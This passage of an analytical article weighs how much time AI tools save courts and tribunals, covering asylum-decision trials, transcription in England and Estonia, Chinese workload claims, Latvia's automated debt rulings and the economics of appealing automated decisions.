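| One chronology in three needs repair | 3 |
| Checking takes 37 minutes | 0 |
| Checking takes as long as the clerk's work | −8 |

An error rate of one in three could be realistic. In 2024, Stanford researchers found that two leading legal research tools made mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries. But the companies say the tools have improved since, and the queries were about law rather than the order of events.

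The saving also depends on whose time is used. If a clerk would otherwise make the chronology but the judge checks the tool's version, the tool replaces the clerk's time with the judge's. If each of her minutes counts as two of the clerk's, using the tool takes the equivalent of 2 + 40 + 6 = 48 clerk minutes, which is worse than working by hand. But this comparison leaves out the time she would probably have spent looking over the clerk's version.

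A judge can compare 30 entries with their sources in twenty minutes, at 40 seconds each. She would find a wrong date this way, but not a missing message about summer. Somebody has to read the file to find that, and reading it was most of what the clerk did in the 45 minutes. If the judge reads the file anyway, as English guidance requires, she can notice gaps as she reads, and the check takes her little extra time. But a proper check removes the time saving if she had hoped to avoid reading the file.

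The formula includes only the errors that somebody finds quickly. Suppose an error that slips through leads to a rehearing that takes a full day, or 480 minutes. One extra rehearing in every 28 cases cancels the 17 minutes saved per case. An error that nobody ever finds takes up no court time, but Anna or Ben suffers the consequences, and no timing study measures them.

### What pilots have measured

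The most detailed figures come from trials with officials who decide asylum claims, whose work resembles judges' fact-finding. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools that Britain's interior ministry tested in 2024. One used a large language model to summarise interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. Officials given the summaries took an average of 23 minutes (32%) less to review a transcript than a comparison group, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The other tool searched the ministry's policy notes on applicants' home countries and saved 37 minutes per case.

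Officials recorded their own times, and the ministry chose offices that were available rather than representative. The trial of the summary tool included 334 cases with the tool and only 95 without it. Reviewers who checked a sample of the decisions found similar quality in both groups. The ministry looked for over-reliance by interviewing users, none of whom felt that the summaries had influenced them. People are bad at noticing such influence, so the interviews are weak evidence against over-reliance.

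The 23 minutes also leave out the time specialists spent reading every summary before officials saw it. The specialists withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, so for every 100 summaries checked, officials saved about 2,090 minutes (91 × 23). If the specialists needed more than 21 minutes per summary, the trial used more staff time than it saved. Without their check, the faulty 9% would have reached officials, who would have had trouble spotting the faults because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. Some officials said they saved little time because these references were missing.

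The experiments with law students also suggest that the form of help matters, because highlighting the original text saved them time and summaries alone did not. A reader following highlights is already looking at the source and can check it while reading.

Courts themselves have published much less. The immigration tribunal in England and Wales has tested AI transcription since early 2025, and EIN's *Lady Chief Justice* reports that Baroness Carr, the country's most senior judge, called the trial "a great success". Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts* lists less note-taking and faster production of documents as "pilot signals" but gives no figures. Parallel Parliament's *HM Courts and Tribunals Service* (2026) records a minister telling a member of parliament that the department had published no estimate of the time transcription would save across the courts, and that the main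 aim was open justice.

The Los Angeles county court began a year-long pilot in March 2026 with a tool from the start-up Learned Hand, for certain civil motions only. The court has not reported a measured saving. Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida whose court is testing AI on old and current cases, told Wu that early results were "very positive". He also said that starting from a draft always takes less time than starting from nothing. That is plausible for typing, but it doesn't count the time a judge needs to disagree with the draft.

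The boldest claim comes from China, where, according to Chen, a report by the Supreme People's Court's information centre said AI had cut the average judge's workload by more than a third and saved citizens 1.7 billion working hours from 2019 to 2021. The centre is responsible for the system it was assessing. To check these figures, an outsider would need to know how the centre measured workload and which judges it compared.

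Benjamin Chen, a legal scholar who has studied Chinese courts with Zhiyu Li, says in Judicature International's *How Technology is Changing Justice in China* that they are "a little skeptical" when courts report that cases now take half as long. He adds that judges have found the cases suggested by search tools too loosely related to help. China also reduced the number of officials who may act as judges, so each remaining judge has more cases. Judges could therefore become busier even if software cuts the time per case.

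### Which tasks to hand over

These results allow a rough ranking, from the lowest risk to the finding of fact to the highest:

| Task | Evidence on time saved | Risk to the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Praise, but no published court figure | Low if the recording survives |
| Searching law and policy | 37 minutes per asylum case | Low if the judge opens the source |
| Translation | No measured figure | Low for routine papers, high for disputed words |
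| Chronologies | 17 minutes in the invented example | Moderate, because events can go missing |
| Summaries of disputed evidence | 23 minutes per asylum case, none in the student experiment | High |
| Draft reasons | Faster writing in a student experiment | High before the judge decides, lower afterwards |

Transcription software can save time even when it makes many mistakes. Estonian courts use a program called Salme, which writes out a hearing with a few seconds' delay, and clerks correct the text. *Estonia* (Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, 2026) puts Salme's reported accuracy at about 92%. If that means eight wrong words in a hundred, the transcript of an hour of speech at 150 words a minute contains about 720 errors. If a clerk needs two hours to correct them and would have needed four to type the whole hearing, the software still saves two hours. But a missing "not" in Clara's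 testimony could matter a great deal.

A judge can't check a translation if she doesn't read the language, even though translation looks just as mechanical. If Ben had written to Anna in Estonian, an AI translator would have had to choose between "sort it out" and "pay it back", and that choice could decide the case. A human translator faces the same choice, but can mention the ambiguity when asked.

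The largest measured saving came from searching policy notes, which contain no evidence about the applicant. Courts can therefore get a good part of the benefit without using software on the disputed facts, but they sometimes go further. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* describes training materials that encourage judges to use AI for summaries of the evidence, timelines and lists of disputed issues, which can then fill in a decision template.

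The risk of using AI to draft depends on when the draft is written. A draft written after the decision, as Rodriguez's are, cannot influence the finding, but it can hide a weak one. A judge who has to explain in her own words why she believed Clara sometimes finds that she can't, and a fluent draft can keep her from noticing the problem.

### Would the queue get shorter?

Even if AI saves judges time, the wait may not get shorter. Baroness Carr told parliament that the immigration tribunal's caseload had risen by 45% in a year. For the same judges to handle 45% more cases in the same hours, each case has to take 69% (1 ÷ 1.45) of its former time. A judge who used to spend a seven-and-a-half-hour day on an appeal would have to save about 2 hours 20 minutes on each one. Saving seventeen minutes on a chronology would help, but it would take many savings of that size to reach the total.

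Estonia shows that digital courts can still slow down. According to *Case load rises, court delays worsen in Estonia in 2025*, from the public broadcaster's ERR News, civil cases in the district courts took 129 days on average in 2025, after getting longer for six years. Contested civil cases in the largest district court took 413 days. Villu Kõve, president of the Supreme Court, visited Ireland and Norway, where judges hear simple cases orally, in old buildings and without transcripts. He was told that one judge may deal with up to 140 such cases in a day, and he found it embarrassing that this was often more efficient than his own high-tech system.

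Software may not be the cause of the delays, since filings rose and nobody passed the judges' examination in 2024. But *Algorithms, Rule of Law, and the Future of Justice* (Cantero Gamito and Gentile, 2023) describes a workshop where Supreme Court participants praised the digital tools for reducing the backlog, while some lower-court judges said that recurrent faults slowed them down and that paper was more efficient. The lower-court judges' experience matters more here because lower courts do most of the fact-finding.

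AI can also create work for courts by making filings easier to write. In ERR News' *Estonian court fines plaintiffs over false AI-generated claims*, the head of Tallinn's administrative court, Kaupo Kruusvee, complains of AI-generated "ballast" that judges still have to read in full. His court had fined ten people who cited nonexistent studies to oppose a logging permit. He grants that AI may help people without lawyers to find arguments. But if every party's filings grow by half, a tool that cuts the judge's reading by a third leaves her with as much to read as before.

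### The robot judge that Estonia did not build

Waiting is an injustice. If Anna waits 413 days for €3,000, she may have to borrow money herself, and Clara's memory of the dinner will fade. In England and Wales, 104,400 asylum appeals were waiting by Eastern Eye's count, nearly double the figure a year earlier. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who heads the civil courts there, has suggested that people may come to prefer machine justice because it would be much quicker and cheaper. Buckland asks whether thousands of formulaic matters need a qualified judge. On this view, courts should let machines decide small claims until somebody appeals, much like Buocz's AI official, instead of trying to save minutes with supervised tools.

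Estonia is the usual example. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) opens with a team there designing an AI to decide claims of up to €7,000, starting with contract disputes. The AI would analyse documents the parties uploaded, and a human judge would hear appeals. Anna's claim would have qualified, but Clara's testimony would have counted only if somebody had written it down.

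Crootof relied on an article in the magazine *Wired* that Buckland also cites. The Estonian government called that article misleading in February 2022. The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) states that the public sector had never had such a project "or even an ambition" for one. The ministry did plan to automate payment orders, a simple procedure for debts that nobody disputes. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that by March 2026 this procedure was semi-automated for claims of up to €8,000. If Ben objected, his case would go to an ordinary court, so the program would never decide whether he promised anything.

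Neighbouring Latvia has gone further. Since 1 July 2026 its courts have issued automatic rulings on undisputed debts of up to €15,000, according to Saeima's *Rulings on certain simple debt recovery cases to be automated* (2026), a notice from the parliament. An electronic seal replaces the judge's signature, according to the accountancy firm BDO. Latvian courts received more than 205,000 of these applications in a year, according to justice ministry figures in *За вашими долгами идут роботы* ("Robots Are Coming for Your Debts", 2026), an article on a Latvian news site. At five minutes each, they would take judges about 17,000 hours. The judges were already applying fixed criteria, so the change removed less human judgment than it might seem.

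The ambition to go beyond undisputed debts remains. In the slides *Towards fully digital courts with AI*, Lauri, an adviser in Estonia's courts division, lists initial drafts of judgments as a next step, but Kruusvee hopes AI will never draft court decisions.

### What few appeals would mean

An appeal is worth making only if the chance of winning, multiplied by the sum at stake, exceeds the cost of appealing. If the fee and a lost day's pay come to €100, a person wrongly told they owe €200 needs a better than even chance of winning. For Ben, with €3,000 at stake, any chance better than one in thirty is enough. Appeals will therefore be rarest in the smallest cases, which are the ones people most want to automate, so a low appeal rate would not show that people are content with automatic decisions, as supporters would claim.

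Courts have already wrongly granted claims that defendants did not contest. Few people who are sued over debts in Los Angeles respond, yet the audit there found that about one judgment in seven should have been smaller or refused. In Estonia, judges noticed that lenders were using payment orders to collect consumer loans that they should never have made. Most borrowers had not objected, and the fast procedure gave the court no way to check the loan. ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* quotes Kai Härmand, a senior judge in Tallinn: "we're just creating more debtors". The courts stopped processing the claims.

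Luha's *Procedural statistics for district, administrative and circuit courts in 2025* counts 31,120 payment-order cases that year, down 34.3%, or about 16,000. Ordinary civil cases rose by only about 2,300. If the halt caused most of the fall, lenders did not take most of those claims to a judge who would have examined the loans, at least not that year.

The episode also supports Crootof's main worry, technological-legal lock-in, in which rules become harder to change once they are in software. The Estonian courts could stop because people working there had noticed the problem and had the authority to act. A fully automatic system would have gone on issuing valid orders until somebody outside it complained.

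Silence sometimes means agreement, since many debtors know they owe the money. A court could find out how often by sending a random half of debtors a simple, pre-filled objection form. If that half objected much more often than the rest, and many of their objections succeeded, much of the earlier silence was resignation or confusion.

Latvia has accidentally begun a rougher version of this test. Debtors used to have 14 days to object, but a registered letter could wait at the post office for up to 30 days, so some people collected their letter after the deadline had passed. They now have 30 days to object. If objections have increased since July, some of the people who used to lose by default had objections to make. The comparison will be imperfect because the same law changed how the courts find debtors' addresses.
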